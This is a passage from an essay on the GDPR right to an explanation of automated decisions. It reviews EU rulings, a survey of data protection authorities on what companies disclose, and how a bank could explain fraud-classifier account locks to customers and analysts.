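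*The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) examines how courts and regulators across the EU have decided whom the right covers, what an explanation must contain, and how to weigh the right against other interests. According to Mike's summary, the rulings consistently required an explanation of the particular decision that helps the person contest it. National courts disagreed on whether the right extends beyond the decisions in Article 22. They did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold everything, but the partial disclosure they allowed may be too little for someone looking for bias or errors. These rulings show that courts take the right seriously, but winning a case doesn't guarantee a usable explanation, as the two Uber drivers found.

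The Dun & Bradstreet ruling of 2025 gave defenders of the right much of what they had argued for, but commentators disagree about how much it helps. Antunes (2025) emphasises that companies can no longer refuse an explanation simply by invoking trade secrets. Palazzo (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, worries that weighing the explanation against trade secrets could hinder accountability, and argues that secrecy should justify a refusal only in exceptional cases.

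Metikoš (2025) is harsher in *A Procedural Sedative*, arguing that companies write their own explanations and would rather calm people down than help them win a dispute. Because the Court considered formulas too technical to be an adequate answer, Metikoš expects that outsiders will hardly be able to check what a company claims, so the right to an explanation would not guarantee an accurate one. Regulators, already overwhelmed, also have to rule on trade secrets, which lets companies "delay, delay, delay".

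That last point goes too far, because the Court does require a true account, though the person who receives it can rarely check it. The proposed remedy is models that people can read directly for high-stakes decisions. The Dutch regulator's draft guidance would help a little. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals*, a personal explanation must include the data used, elements such as the weights and intermediate steps, and how the data led to the result. With a simple model, that might be enough for someone to redo the calculation.

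### What people ask for and what they get

Custers and Heijne surveyed the data protection authorities of 30 European countries between December 2020 and July 2021, and 21 replied. They asked the authorities what companies generally provide when someone requests access to data used in automated decisions, and what companies would have to provide for the information to be meaningful. They also interviewed experts from seven privacy organisations.

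| Information | Authorities that said companies provide it | Authorities that called it essential |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected from the person | 100% | 88% |
| Data from other sources | 64% | 81% |
| Data inferred about the person | 67% | 81% |
| The category or profile assigned to the person | 58% | 88% |
| How the algorithm works, or its rationale | 30% | 69% |
| The program code | 0% | 6% |

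The gap is widest for the information that Article 15(1)(h) specifically requires. Only three of the ten authorities that answered said companies describe how their algorithms work. Five of 16 did not consider this essential, although the law requires it. Companies were no better at describing consequences. Of eight authorities, one saw companies list the pros and cons for the person, and two saw them quantify the effects.

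Ten authorities said companies cite trade secrets or intellectual property when people complain about access, while four said this did not happen in the complaints they received. The French regulator added that some companies give no reason why disclosure would harm their secrets.

Hardly anyone complained about automated decisions. About half the authorities had separate figures on complaints about access, and of those, only Malta and Spain mentioned any about Article 15(1)(h), with one complaint each. The Maltese complaint predated the GDPR. People may complain so rarely because they are satisfied, don't know about the right, or don't know that a decision was automated. The answers in the table make satisfaction the least likely explanation.

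These are regulators' impressions from a handful of countries, not a count of letters, and Custers and Heijne warn that they looked mainly at disputed cases. The survey also predates the 2025 ruling, and companies may answer better now that the Court has told them what it expects.

It is harder to say whether a good explanation helps people win a dispute. Edwards and Veale cite a 1987 experiment by Berry and Broadbent in which explanations tied to the user's own input helped people do a task far better than general explanations did, even though both gave the same amount of information. The result supports the Court's decision to require an explanation of the individual result, but the task was a computer search, not a dispute with a bank.

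*Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) reports interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation about a hypothetical welfare agency that uses AI to allocate benefits. It distinguishes descriptive from normative explainability, and challenges in court from challenges elsewhere. Someone refused a benefit may need both descriptive and normative explanations, because an accurate account of how the model reached the refusal doesn't show whether the refusal was justified. For example, the agency could accurately describe a rule that is unlawful.

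An explanation may also be worth something to a person who loses. Metikoš cites research showing that people value transparency and being heard even when neither affects the outcome. Metikoš warns that this preference also makes people easier to manipulate, because a considerate letter can make them accept a decision they should have challenged.

### Where the two sides part

Few people use the right, which critics see as a failure, but OQ's case suggests that one determined claimant can be enough. The ruling on her score affects every agency in the EU whose scores lenders rely on. SCHUFA has since replaced its secret score with twelve published criteria, although it may have had other reasons too. The burden on such claimants is heavy, as Edwards and Veale predicted, and the Amsterdam drivers had support from a union and Worker Info Exchange. The right seems to work best when an organisation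 uses it on people's behalf, which the GDPR allows.

**Would oversight of whole systems do better?** Uber's drivers both went to court and complained to a regulator. The Amsterdam lawsuits led to an appeal ruling in April 2023, less than three years after Uber's messages to the drivers. The Dutch regulator took about six years to issue its fine, but its case covered every driver the software had blocked, and Uber had stopped the practices by then. The regulator's investigation began with complaints from 171 drivers, which supports Kaminski's view that individual rights and oversight of whole systems depend on each other.

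In several Hungarian cases, the duty to explain helped people who never received an explanation. The security agencies withdrew their objections to these foreigners instead of disclosing the essence of their grounds, perhaps because they had no good reason or preferred to protect a source. This is probably the best evidence for defenders of the right to explanation, though it comes from judges applying the right to a court and not from the GDPR.

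The critics are clearly right that individual rights cannot reveal harm to groups. Statistics collected by the European Commission showed that at least five in six people flagged by passenger screening were wrong matches. No passenger could have discovered this by asking about her own flight. In the Wiesbaden case, SCHUFA has to tell OQ whether it used data about her neighbourhood, but she will not learn whether the score treats people from that neighbourhood unfairly.

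### One explanation for the customer and the analyst

The bank customer and the fraud analyst both want to know why the software locked the account. Loredan, in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, argues that users, specialists, engineers and regulators need different levels of detail. The customer and the analyst also know different things. The analyst can see the threshold, thousands of other logins and the list of phones used in thefts, but she doesn't know that the customer is on holiday. The customer knows about the holiday but has little of the analyst's information.

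The analyst and the customer can both use the same facts: the unknown phone, the login from Portugal and the transfer to a new payee. The analyst compares them with other logins, and the customer compares them with what she did that week. The bank could therefore keep one record of each lock and send the customer an edited copy once she has proved who she is. This is safer than writing a separate explanation for her, because two explanations can contradict each other, as CK's two credit ratings did. If the customer's letter is an extract from the analyst's record, a regulator can compare the two, which partly answers Metikoš's objection that nobody checks. The record still has to describe accurately how the classifier reached its decision.

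The type of explanation determines what the bank should leave out. Edwards and Veale list four types for an individual case: what change in the data would have altered the result, which past cases were most similar, what kind of people got the same result, and how often the model is wrong about similar people.

Similar past cases can help an analyst, but the bank can't show a customer other people's logins. A counterfactual explanation can help a thief. Error rates are useful to both the analyst and the customer, and reveal little to a thief. In the hypothetical service with 1,090 locks a day, about 11 in 12 affect honest customers. An analyst who knows this won't treat the lock itself as strong evidence of theft, and a customer could quote the figure when she complains. The Court of Justice has not required companies to disclose error rates, and few companies are likely to volunteer them.

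The explanation the analyst gets helps most honest customers more than the one they could request themselves. If good explanations cut a review from ten minutes to two, checking all 1,090 locks would take about 36 hours instead of 182. Five analysts could do that in a working day, and most honest customers would get their accounts back without asking.

A letter would then matter most to the few honest customers whose locks an analyst wrongly confirms. But they may have no right under the GDPR to an explanation of that decision, because an analyst made it.
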